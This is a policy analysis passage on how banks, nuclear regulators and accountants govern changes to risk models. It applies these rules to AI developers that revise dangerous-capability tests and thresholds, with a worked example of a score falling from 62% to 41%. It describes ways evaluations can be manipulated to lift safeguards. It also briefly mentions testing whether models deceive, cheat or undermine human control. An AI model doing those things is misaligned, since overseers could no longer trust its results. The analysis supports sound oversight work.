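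SR 26-2, which replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026, is less demanding. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and a third agency wrote that it "does not set forth enforceable standards" and that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice. The 2011 guidance was not law either, but the OCC relied on it in 2012 when it criticized JPMorgan's validators for failing to provide effective challenge.

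SR 26-2 keeps the idea of effective challenge but still has no separate rule for changes that lower reported risk. Under the guidance, a bank may have to use a model before validation is complete, for example to meet "an urgent business need". The bank should then consider the model's limitations more carefully and set controls, such as limits on its use. A trading unit in breach of its limit could easily regard a lower VaR as an urgent need.

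The agencies also changed their explanation of why managers question models. According to the 2011 version, managers were especially likely to do so when a result affected them and they disagreed with it. According to the 2026 version, they may do so "particularly when the outcomes are unexpected". The new wording attributes their questions to surprise, although the experiments by Celniker and Ditto suggest that people's wishes also influence what they question.

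SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". In a bulletin on the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information on how banks use such systems. The exclusion applies to AI that banks use, so it doesn't affect developers who test their own models for dangerous abilities.

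### Explaining a change to investors

Listed companies must also explain changes in their risk models to investors. Under the SEC's *Quantitative and qualitative disclosures about market risk* (2013), known as Item 305, a company that makes a material change to a model's key features or assumptions must "explain the reasons for the change" and give comparable figures. It can either recalculate the previous year's figures with the new method or report both years under the old method alongside the new result.

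The second option is much like publishing the results of a parallel run. For the first quarter of 2012, JPMorgan would have reported a VaR of $67 million from the new model alongside $129 million from the old one. Investors could have asked why the new figure was about half the old one, even without understanding the model.

JPMorgan reported only the lower figure in April 2012. According to a Bloomberg story quoted by Better Markets, the bank later defended this by calling the new model an "interim change". The bank had returned to the old model by the time it filed its quarterly report in May, so it believed there was "no model change" to disclose under the SEC's rules.

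The wording of Item 305 gives this argument some support, because the rule concerns the methods behind the figures in a filing, and the May filing used the same method as the year before. But a rule that compares one filing with the last can miss a change that begins and ends between them. Investors had the lower figure for almost a month without an explanation. In the May filing, the bank doubled the figure and said only that its method was consistent with that of 2011. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, an analyst or investor asked on a call that day why the model had changed. Dimon replied that the bank made "constant changes and updates to models" and did not mention that it had reinstated the old one.

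SEC staff did question the next reduction, asking JPMorgan to explain the model it adopted in September 2012, which had lowered average total VaR by $36 million in that quarter. JPMorgan Chase (2013) agreed to disclose that the model used data on the actual credit indices, which it believed represented the portfolio's risks more directly. It also gave the average reduction over the second half of the year, $22 million, but did not recalculate earlier periods. Readers could add back the $22 million to estimate what the old model would have shown, but they had no figures from the new model for the first half of the year, when the traders built up their largest positions. JPMorgan was already under investigation, so the exchange is weak evidence of how the SEC treats an ordinary reduction.

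### Two proposals from the Senate

After the losses, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations proposed treating changes that lower reported risk differently from changes that raise it. It wanted regulators to require disclosure of any model that "materially lowers the purported risk or regulatory capital requirements" of a portfolio, and to investigate the model. Regulators would also have investigated justified reductions, but could have allowed them.

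Regulators might have been able to manage the workload, at least for the trading models that determine capital. Sizova found 146 revisions that lowered requirements at 17 banks over 18 years, or about one per bank every two years. The banks may have made others that they did not publish. Regulators would also have had far more revisions to investigate if they had to cover models used for internal limits, since JPMorgan alone had hundreds of VaR models.

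At the time, the Federal Reserve's manual told examiners to ask further questions when a bank's model used unconventional techniques. Levin's letter proposed instead that regulators bar such techniques until the bank showed that the results were "at least as accurate and reliable as those used in a prior model". Neither JPMorgan's validators nor its regulators had tested West End, a set of calculations in the bank's new VaR model that contributed to the model's failure.

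This proposal puts the burden of proof on the bank, so a change backed by weak evidence would not go through. But its test is how unusual a technique is, and conventional changes can also lower reported risk. For example, a bank can reduce its VaR by replacing a turbulent year of data with a quiet one. An unconventional technique that correctly raised reported risk would also have to wait for approval.

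Banks could sometimes provide the required proof easily. If losses never exceed the old 95% VaR in a year and exceed the new one on 12 days, the new model has the better record, and the regulator should probably accept the lower figure. For losses that happen once in a generation, neither model would have a useful record, so few banks could meet the standard.

Levin also wanted regulators to consider requiring all banks to use standard models. Traders could then no longer choose a model for its favourable results, but every bank would share the standard models' errors.

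### European approval thresholds

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sets numerical thresholds for changes to the models that banks use for capital. Certain kinds of change need the supervisor's permission whatever their effect. For others, the requirement depends on how far the change moves the result:

| Type of model | Effect that requires permission | Effect that requires notice before use |
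|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | A fall of 1.5% in the bank's total risk-weighted assets for credit, or of 15% in those the model covers | A fall of 5% in the risk-weighted assets the model covers |
| Operational risk (no longer allowed) | A fall of 10% in the capital requirement | None |
| Market risk | A rise or fall of 10% in a risk figure, or of 5% in the combined requirement | None |

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit, and one model covers €10 billion of them. A new version of the model that lowers that amount to €8.4 billion needs the supervisor's permission. A version that lowers it to €9.2 billion needs two months' notice, during which the supervisor can object. A version that raises it to €11.6 billion meets neither threshold, so the bank may only have to report it afterwards.

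The bank must calculate these effects on an unchanged set of loans, so it cannot use a change in its lending to hide the model's effect. It may not split a material change into smaller ones, and if it is unsure how to classify a change, it must choose the stricter category.

The market-risk thresholds may apply in both directions because trading positions change quickly, so a model that raises VaR for today's positions could lower it for next month's. JPMorgan's new model halved the unit's VaR in late January 2012, and by early April its figure was 65% below the old model's. The European rule partly addresses this by requiring the bank to compare its results with and without the change for up to 15 business days and use the largest difference. A comparison begun in late January would have ended long before April.

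The thresholds for credit models can miss a series of small reductions. Ten genuinely separate changes that each lower a model's risk-weighted assets by 4.9% would lower them by about 40% in total. If the model accounts for less than about 30% of the bank's total risk-weighted assets, none of the ten would reach a numerical threshold. Supervisors could look for this by counting how many proposed reductions fall just below 5% or 15%.

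The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would make the thresholds more important. They were originally a backstop to a long list of changes that needed permission regardless of their effect. Under the draft, that list would shrink to fundamental changes, such as completely redesigning a model. Removing years of data, for example, would normally need only advance notice unless it lowered risk-weighted assets enough to cross a threshold. The Commission still had to endorse the draft when the EBA published it in March 2026.

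The EBA wanted to leave supervisors more time to investigate weak models on their own initiative. The draft should also help banks correct figures that are too low, because they could make more of those corrections without permission.

A threshold based on the size of the fall in risk-weighted assets would miss dangerous changes that have no immediate effect on the figures. The draft would also remove the automatic need for permission when a bank changes its validation framework. Weaker validation might leave today's risk-weighted assets untouched but let several poor models through later. The threshold would catch those models only if each one lowered the figure by enough.

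There is no good evidence yet on whether the European rule makes banks' estimates more accurate. Casellina and colleagues found cautious estimates from years when the rule was in force, but closer supervision may explain them instead.

### Nuclear safety margins

Operators of American nuclear plants also use models to show that their plants are within a limit. An operator might calculate how high the pressure inside the containment building would rise in an accident, and the result has to be below the pressure the building was designed for. In May 2025 the president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its regulations wholesale by November 2026. The rules described below are those in force when the order was signed.

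Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, which governs changes that operators can make without prior approval, covers the methods behind these calculations. An operator may change part of a method only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". It may switch to a different method only if the NRC has already approved that method for the intended use, whether the switch raises or lowers the result.

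The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, explained the rule's use of "conservative" in guidelines that the NRC endorsed in 2000. For example, if the design limit is 50 pounds per square inch and the present method gives a peak of 45, a revised method that gives 48 is conservative. The operator can adopt that method, but needs approval before adopting one that gives 40.

The plant is the same in each case, but the lower result gives the operator ten pounds of room under the limit instead of five, and the operator could use that room for later changes without asking the NRC. JPMorgan's traders gained $29 million of room under their VaR limit in much the same way. The nuclear rule requires the operator to justify the extra room before using it, whereas JPMorgan approved the lower figure and postponed a decision on the limit.

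A second rule, section 50.46, covers models of the emergency cooling system. These estimate how hot the metal tubes around the fuel would get if the reactor lost its coolant, and the limit is 2,200°F. The operator must report a change or error within 30 days if it moves the estimate by more than 50°F in either direction, or if "the sum of the absolute magnitudes" of several smaller changes exceeds 50°F. The operator must also propose a date for a new analysis or other corrective action.

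Suppose one correction lowers the estimate by 30°F and the next raises it by 30°F. The estimate is back where it started, but the changes add up to 60°F, so the operator must report them. This is sensible because two corrections that cancel out for one kind of accident may not cancel out for another. A running total would also close the gap in the European rule. If banks had to add up their changes to a credit model and report once the total passed 5%, the second 4.9% reduction would trigger a report.

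The two nuclear rules treat the direction of a change differently because they serve different purposes, and a regulator could reasonably want both. Section 50.59 requires approval for a change that creates new room under a limit. Section 50.46 applies regardless of direction because it is meant to detect when a model has moved too far from the last accepted version.

In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to allow realistic cooling models as an alternative to deliberately pessimistic ones, provided that operators accounted for the uncertainty. This is evidence that a strict approval system that gives lower risk figures extra scrutiny can still accept justified reductions. Serious accidents are too rare to tell whether the rules have prevented any.

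### Conservatism and neutrality in accounting

Accountants have argued for much longer about whether good news should need stronger proof than bad news. A company that overstates its profit, like a bank that understates its risk, looks safer than it is. To counter this, traditional accounting records likely losses early and waits for firm evidence before recording gains.

International accounting standards still contain rules of this kind. Suppose a company is being sued for €10 million and is suing a supplier for the same amount, and each claimant has a 70% chance of winning. The company must record a liability for the first case because it will more likely than not have to pay, but it may not record an asset for the second until the income is "virtually certain".

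In *The Conservatism Principle and the Asymmetric Timeliness of Earnings*, Basu (1997) defined conservatism as accountants' tendency to require more verification of good news than of bad news. He measured news by changes in American companies' share prices. Profits in the same year were two to six times as sensitive to falling share prices as to rising ones, which suggests that accountants recorded bad news sooner.

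The size of this effect is uncertain. Patatoukas and Thomas (2011) applied the test to the previous year's profits, which could not have reflected later news, and still found a difference. Ball, Kothari and Nikolaev (2013) replied that researchers could correct for this bias in the test, and that companies still recorded bad news sooner than good news once it was corrected.

Watts (2003), in *Conservatism in Accounting*, gave the main argument for verifying good news more strictly than bad news. Managers know more than outsiders, often gain from high reported profits, and may have left before an exaggeration comes to light. Their errors are therefore likely to lean towards overstatement, which stricter verification offsets. Lenders also have more to lose from overstated assets than to gain from understated ones, because they receive no more than the agreed repayment however well the borrower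 does. The same reasoning supports stricter checks on model changes that lower VaR when traders choose which models to propose.

Standard setters have mostly preferred neutrality, meaning that accounts should not be biased toward caution or optimism. Their best argument is that caution in one year can exaggerate performance in the next. If a company values goods worth €100 million at €80 million to be safe, it reports a loss of €20 million this year. When it sells the goods for €100 million next year, it reports a profit of €20 million that it did not earn that year. Investors who compare the two years see an improvement that never happened, and managers can time such a recovery to suit themselves.

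Overstated risk creates a similar problem for a bank. If its models are known to be too cautious, traders have a good reason to ask for lower figures, and reviewers will find it harder to tell a justified cut from an excessive one.

The International Accounting Standards Board, which sets the standards used in most countries, tried to combine the two views in 2018. It restored "prudence", meaning caution under uncertainty, to its general principles, after having dropped the word in 2010. But it added that prudence "does not imply a need for asymmetry", so accountants should be equally careful about overstating and understating. Individual standards can still treat gains and losses differently, as the rule on lawsuits does.

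These positions are easier to reconcile for risk models than for company accounts. Reviewers can demand stronger evidence before accepting a lower figure and still aim for the most accurate figure once they have it. A bank can also add a visible safety margin by setting a lower risk limit. Watts was mainly concerned with the standard of proof, and the standard setters' objection applies most strongly to a margin hidden in the figure. Requiring stronger evidence still creates some hidden margin, because reported risk stays too high while a justified reduction awaits approval.

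Some evidence suggests that the stricter treatment of good news helps lenders. Jieying Zhang (2008), in *The Contracting Benefits of Accounting Conservatism to Lenders and Borrowers*, found that companies with more conservative accounts were more likely to breach their loan conditions after a sharp fall in their share price. Lenders therefore got an earlier warning, much as a bank does when a unit exceeds its VaR limit. More conservative borrowers also paid lower interest rates, so they appear to have benefited too.

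Companies partly choose how cautiously to report, and the cautious ones may have been safer borrowers anyway. A stronger test would compare similar companies after a regulator required stricter proof from only some of them. The lending evidence also depends on lenders being able to act on a warning. JPMorgan's managers received warnings from several risk measures in early 2012 but let the traders continue.

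## Validation rules for AI developers, with a worked example

California's and New York's laws on advanced AI require a developer to explain any important change to its published safety framework. Neither law has a separate rule for changing a test, although changing a test can exempt a model from a safeguard just as changing a threshold can.

### What developers must do now

California was the first state to pass a law specifically about the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law's core provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This duty applies equally whether the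 change loosens or tightens the framework, and nobody outside the company has to approve the change.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 eight days after it narrowed its standard for protecting model weights. Under California's 30-day deadline, a developer could do the same today and wait until 22 days after the release to publish its reasons. Anthropic's own policy is stricter on this point, because the company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

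California also requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators when they release a model. A developer does not have to explain how its tests differ from those used on its previous model. A new test may still count as a material modification, but that probably depends on how the developer wrote its framework. Replacing a test changes the framework if the framework names that test and a score, but a developer that promises only suitable evaluations can replace every test without changing the framework. Developers therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, because precise ones bring more duties.

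California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might break this rule by publishing a lower score from a new test beside a threshold meant for the old one. But the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that sincerely preferred the new test would have a fair defence.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same 30-day rule, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can face the same fines.

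Two provisions could make New York's law more useful for tests. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds and assessments, which leaves less room for vagueness. A new office inside the state's financial regulator can also add reporting requirements that help safety and transparency. It could probably use that power to make developers report when they change tests, without a new law. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

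A European Union code of practice spells out what the AI Act requires of these developers. Williams and Freund think the safety reports it calls for contain roughly the same information as Anthropic's risk reports. Readers can compare successive reports, but comparing their scores means little if the developer changed the test in between.

California lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the state ways to check them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) supports this approach but says the state still needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists the first steps. The state will license auditors whom developers may choose to hire, with the licensing criteria due in May 2027, and will keep a register of AI auditors from 2029. In September 2026 the governor asked state agencies for recommendations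 on compulsory verification and on auditors who work inside the companies. None of these steps yet requires a developer to accept an audit.

Anthropic's first policy set firmer rules for its tests than it has now, and relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic abandoned that approach in October 2024, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also replaced fixed requirements, such as spending 1% of a model's computing budget on elicitation, with a general duty to match the effort an attacker would make. The old rules had not worked smoothly. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones it believed were a better test, without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to.

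Anthropic's risk reports must describe its evaluations and their results. They also explain changes to safeguards, but the policy does not require them to do the same for changes to tests. Adding that requirement would take one line and place very little burden on Anthropic.

| | Change to the published framework | Change to a test |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | No separate duty |
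| New York, from January 2027 | The same | No separate duty, but the regulator can add one |
| Anthropic's policy | The board approves it after consulting the oversight trust | No approval; the risk report gives the current tests and results |

### Reviewers inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could notice a change of test that the company is not legally required to announce. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team has six members, a workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

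METR can tell readers whether a conclusion depends on the missing material. In its November assessment, METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The same approach would work well for tests. Without revealing any of the test questions, a reviewer could write that Anthropic had replaced a test, that the new one gave lower scores and that the explanation was convincing.

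Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR, and the two organizations are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties would often have to decline the audit.

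These are serious objections, though METR has already publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's July models. Gyges is clearly right about authority. METR's role is to assess and report, so it could criticize a bad change of test but could not stop it. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors have real authority, but it achieves little if they don't use it, and JPMorgan's supervisor never questioned the new VaR model.

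OpenAI's arrangement is narrower but in one respect better for this purpose, because one outside organization is reviewing the tests themselves and not only the scores. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to assess its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, including how well they detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

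Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. One question in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether OpenAI's evaluations can bring out attempts by a model to undermine human control. Apollo may publicly explain what limits OpenAI placed on its work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. The announced subjects also do not include the tests of biological and cyberattack skills that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold in OpenAI's framework. This limit matters more here because those are the tests where a lower score benefits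 the company most.

Continuous access for outside evaluators would help with those tests too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to the older practice of giving outsiders only the finished model shortly before release, because some of the worst risks arise earlier, inside the company. Outsiders who arrive that late also see only the finished test, so they cannot know whether the developer tried other versions first.

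### Eight candidate rules

The evidence from banks, physics and nuclear power suggests eight rules for changing a dangerous-capability evaluation or its threshold. Most have a precedent in another field, but applying them to AI developers is an inference. Nobody has shown that any of them makes AI safety tests more accurate.

| Rule | Failure it answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Run both tests on earlier models | Nobody asks why the score fell | Normal practice for bank models; inference for AI |
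| Reset the threshold when the scale changes | An old limit becomes looser under a new measure | Bank examiner's expectation at JPMorgan; inference for AI |
| Approve the method before anyone knows the new model's score | The developer picks the test that gives the best result | Blind analysis and trial registration; Anthropic's abandoned plan for board approval |
| Use a reviewer outside the release team | The reviewer wants the same result as the developer | Bank guidance; Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers |
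| Publish both scores | Outsiders see only the lower figure | Disclosure rule for listed companies; ARC Prize's practice |
| Keep a running total of changes | Many small reductions escape review | Nuclear cooling rule; inference for AI |
| Require outside approval to lower reported risk after a model crosses a threshold | A new test ends a breach | Nuclear and European bank rules; inference for AI |
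| Plant errors in both directions | Nobody knows what reviewers miss | Inference from the formula for bias |

### A score that falls from 62% to 41%

Suppose a developer must add stronger safeguards once a model scores 50% on a test of cyberattack skills. Its new model scores 62%. The developer then replaces many of the questions, and the model scores 41% on the revised test. The release team concludes that the model is below the threshold. The numbers are invented.

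A reviewer asks the team to run the revised test on four earlier models, using the same tools and the same number of attempts:

| | Old test | Revised test | Revised score divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 13% | 0.65 |
| Model B | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Model C | 40% | 26% | 0.65 |
| Model D | 48% | 32% | 0.67 |
| New model | 62% | 41% | 0.66 |

Every model scores about two-thirds as high on the revised test as on the old one. The revised test is simply harder, and the new model's 21-point drop is in line with the earlier models' results. The old threshold of 50% corresponds to about 33% on the revised test (50 × 0.66), so the new model still crosses it at 41%.

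If the team had left the threshold at 50%, it would have loosened the threshold considerably without proposing a change, because a model would need about 76% on the old test to score 50% on the revised one. JPMorgan loosened a VaR limit in much the same way, by keeping the limit unchanged when it adopted a model that produced lower risk estimates.

The converted threshold is an estimate. If each test has 200 independent questions, the eight-point gap between 41% and 33% has a standard error of a little over four points, including the uncertainty in the conversion. The gap is then slightly less than two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The old test result is stronger evidence, because 62% is about 3.5 standard errors above the 50% threshold. Model D makes the conversion more reliable because its old score of 48% is close to the threshold, so the team has to extend the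 pattern by only two points. If the best earlier model had scored 20%, the conversion would be much less reliable.

If the new model had instead scored 30% on the revised test while the earlier models scored as before, its score would have been 11 points below the 41% that the pattern predicts. The harder questions could not explain that gap. Perhaps the new model had memorized leaked answers to the old test, in which case the lower score is better evidence of its ability. Or perhaps the revised test gives it tools that it uses badly. Reviewers could compare its results on leaked and unleaked questions and repeat the test with other tools. Until they knew the cause, the 30% score would not justify removing the safeguards.

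### When the threshold should stay where it is

Converting the threshold is right when the new test uses a different scale, but it can be wrong when the new test corrects a mistake. Suppose that about a third of the old test's passes were failed attacks that its automatic grader had wrongly accepted. The four earlier models would show the same pattern as before, but the right threshold would depend on why the developer chose 50%.

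If the developer reasoned that a model able to complete half the tasks would be dangerous, the threshold should stay at 50%. The new model really completes 41% of them, so it is below the threshold. But the developer may have watched experts work with a model that scored 50% on the old test and concluded that this model was dangerous. That model really completed about 33% of the tasks, so the threshold should fall to 33%, which puts the new model above it. The developer has to record its reason for a threshold when it sets one, because running both tests on earlier models cannot show which reason it had.

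Better elicitation raises the same problem in the other direction. In ARC Prize's adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% instead of 62.7%. If that had been a dangerous-capability evaluation with a threshold of 75%, raising the threshold in proportion to the score would have moved it to about 120%, which no model can reach. The earlier score would have understated the model's ability, so the threshold should have stayed at 75%.

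A developer that wants to release a model can therefore keep the threshold when scores fall, saying it has corrected a mistake, and raise the threshold when scores rise, saying the scale has changed. Either argument may be right in a particular case, but using each one only when it helps a release is good evidence of unequal scrutiny.

Publishing both scores lets outsiders make this check. In the example, the system card would give 62% and 41% for the new model, 50% and 33% for the threshold, and the reason for the conversion. It should also give the number of versions the developer tried. The questions can stay secret, but trusted outsiders would need enough detail to rerun both tests. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests important alongside access.

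A full comparison will sometimes be impractical. Rerunning an automatic test on four old models may take a day or two, but repeating a laboratory study with human participants could take months. In that case, the developer might compare the old and new methods on one earlier model and report how uncertain the conversion between them is. Comparison is even harder when the new method has no scale. In its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic could at least have asked the same people about the previous model. If they had given the same answers about both, that might have meant the survey couldn't detect a difference.

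### Approval before and after the score

The developer in the example revised its test after seeing the 62% score. Even if its reasons were good, nobody can be sure that it would have made the same revision after a score of 45%. It could have avoided this doubt by setting the questions, the tools, the number of attempts and the threshold before testing the new model, and giving a copy of the plan to an outside body. Physicists who use blind analysis settle their methods in advance for the same reason.

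Anthropic's experience shows the difficulty. A board that meets a few times a year cannot approve tests that change every month, but a small standing group of evaluators probably could. New models also break tests in unexpected ways, for example by cheating, so developers must be free to repair a test after seeing a result. They could still report the result of the method they had registered.

Strict timetables can also make tests worse. Anthropic's first policy called for a full assessment every three months, and the company found that testing so often lowered the quality of its tests. It extended the interval to six months. An approval rule with a tight deadline could have a similar effect, because developers might register whichever test was ready.

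The reviewer should be outside the release team, and for important changes outside the company, since employees on any team can gain from a release if they own shares. Anthropic's policy already has suitable standards for the people who formally review its risk reports. Neither the reviewers nor their managers may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there, and the reviewing organization should not depend entirely on AI companies for its income. The policy's timing is less suitable for a change of test, because reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive has already approved it.

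A developer has the strongest motive to find fault with a test once a model has crossed a threshold. If a rule required outside approval at that point, the developer in the example would have to keep the safeguards until a reviewer accepted the lower score or the higher threshold. JPMorgan's new VaR model would also have needed approval, because the unit was over its limit when the bank adopted the model.

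Such a rule could keep bad tests in use. The developer can limit the harm by adopting the revised test immediately for research and for later models, so that only the decision about the present model waits. But that wait can still do harm. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that 20 of 100 risk-lowering changes are wrong, and that reviewers stop 18 of those but also delay 72 of the 80 correct changes and reject the other eight. If a rejection does as much harm as five delays, the reviews do as much harm as 112 delays. They are worthwhile if a wrong change does more harm than about six delays. A mistake about weapons or major cyberattacks would easily meet that standard, but a mistake about a minor safeguard might not.

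Developers could also avoid the rule by changing the test just before a model crosses the threshold, so the approval requirement should begin when the developer starts testing a model, or when an earlier model comes within an agreed distance of the threshold. Reviewers also need a deadline, or they could block a sound correction by doing nothing. If they miss it, a second reviewer could decide, which is safer than approving the change automatically.

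### Small changes and planted errors

A developer that needs approval only for large changes can avoid it by making several small ones. Suppose it revises a test three times, each revision lowers every model's score by 6% of its previous value, and the threshold stays at 50%. The first revision is equivalent to raising the threshold on the original test to 53%, the second to 57% and the third to 60%. Each step adds less than five points, but together they add ten. If outside review began once the running total passed five points, the second revision would trigger it.

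The developer should always measure the total change against the original test, and keep a few old models so that it can. It also helps to add up the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, as the nuclear cooling rule does, because a rise and a fall that cancel out on average may have affected different models.

These rules assume that reviewers are as good at finding mistakes that lower reported risk as mistakes that raise it. Developers could test this by planting errors of both kinds. One error might make the grader count successful attacks as failures, which lowers the score, and a matching error might make it count failed attacks as successes, which raises it. Someone outside the review would keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before anyone used the results.

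Suppose reviewers receive 40 planted errors, 20 that raise reported risk and 20 that lower it, and catch 18 of the first kind but only six of the second. The difference in catch rates is 60 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36 to 84. Forty errors would therefore be enough to reveal a very uneven process, but not a modestly uneven one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 70% and 60%, the developer would need about 350 errors of each kind, which is only realistic if several companies pool their results or AI systems do much of the reviewing.

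Planted errors would also let developers estimate both catch rates, which the formula for bias requires and nobody has measured. But reviewers who expect planted errors may work harder than usual, artificial mistakes may be easier to find than real ones, and someone might forget to remove a planted error.

### Equal scrutiny, stricter scrutiny or outside approval

Developers and regulators could apply these rules equally to all changes, apply stricter ones to risk-lowering changes, or send every major change to an outsider.

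The best argument for equal scrutiny is that it is simple and would already be a large improvement. A comparison on earlier models, a converted threshold and two published scores would have exposed the mistake in the example, and all three can be required whether a change raises or lowers reported risk. The direction is also not always clear. A new harness may raise one model's score and lower another's, and Anthropic's rewritten threshold for new biological weapons could have been looser or stricter. Equal rules also give nobody a reason to exaggerate. If staff know that a warning is deliberately too high, they may ignore the next one. A developer that follows equal rules can also more credibly say that its figure is its best estimate.

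Developers choose which changes to propose, so a reviewer who scrutinizes every change equally may still approve a one-sided set of corrections. Stricter scrutiny of changes that lower reported risk can offset this, and it puts more effort where a mistake would do more harm. The case for stricter scrutiny is strongest when a model has already crossed a threshold and the developer has seen the result it wants to change.

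Stricter scrutiny could backfire. If a demanding test is hard to relax later, a developer may choose an easy one at the start, or set a threshold so high that it never needs to raise it. Evaluators may also learn that nobody questions an exaggerated danger. Regulators could reduce the first problem by reviewing new tests as well as changes to old ones. To limit exaggeration, reviewers should ask for the best estimate first, then let the developer add a visible safety margin. The planted errors would show whether reviewers still let exaggerations through.

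If outsiders must approve every major change, nobody has to decide whether a change raises or lowers reported risk, and the developer cannot avoid review by describing a looser test as a technical improvement. An outsider who sees all the changes can also notice if the developer corrects only the mistakes that delay its releases. This rule would suit a mature industry with well-funded auditors and tests that stay in use for years.

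AI developers do not have those conditions yet. METR has six people inside Anthropic and is one of the four organizations working at OpenAI. Bank supervisors, who have far more staff, recently narrowed the range of changes that need their approval because the volume had become a strain. Williams and Freund suggest that developers could help outside reviewers grow by committing in advance to work with them. Until there are more reviewers, requiring them to review everything would probably lead to long delays or hasty approvals.

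For now, it seems best to give every change the same basic checks and also require outside approval for any change that would release a model from a safeguard that the old test and threshold required. This keeps the extra work small. In the example, the revised test with a threshold of 33% leaves the new model on the same side of the threshold as before, so the developer could adopt it after the basic checks. Only the proposal to keep the threshold at 50% would go to the outside reviewer, and the developer would have to show that the old test was wrong, not merely easier than the revised one.
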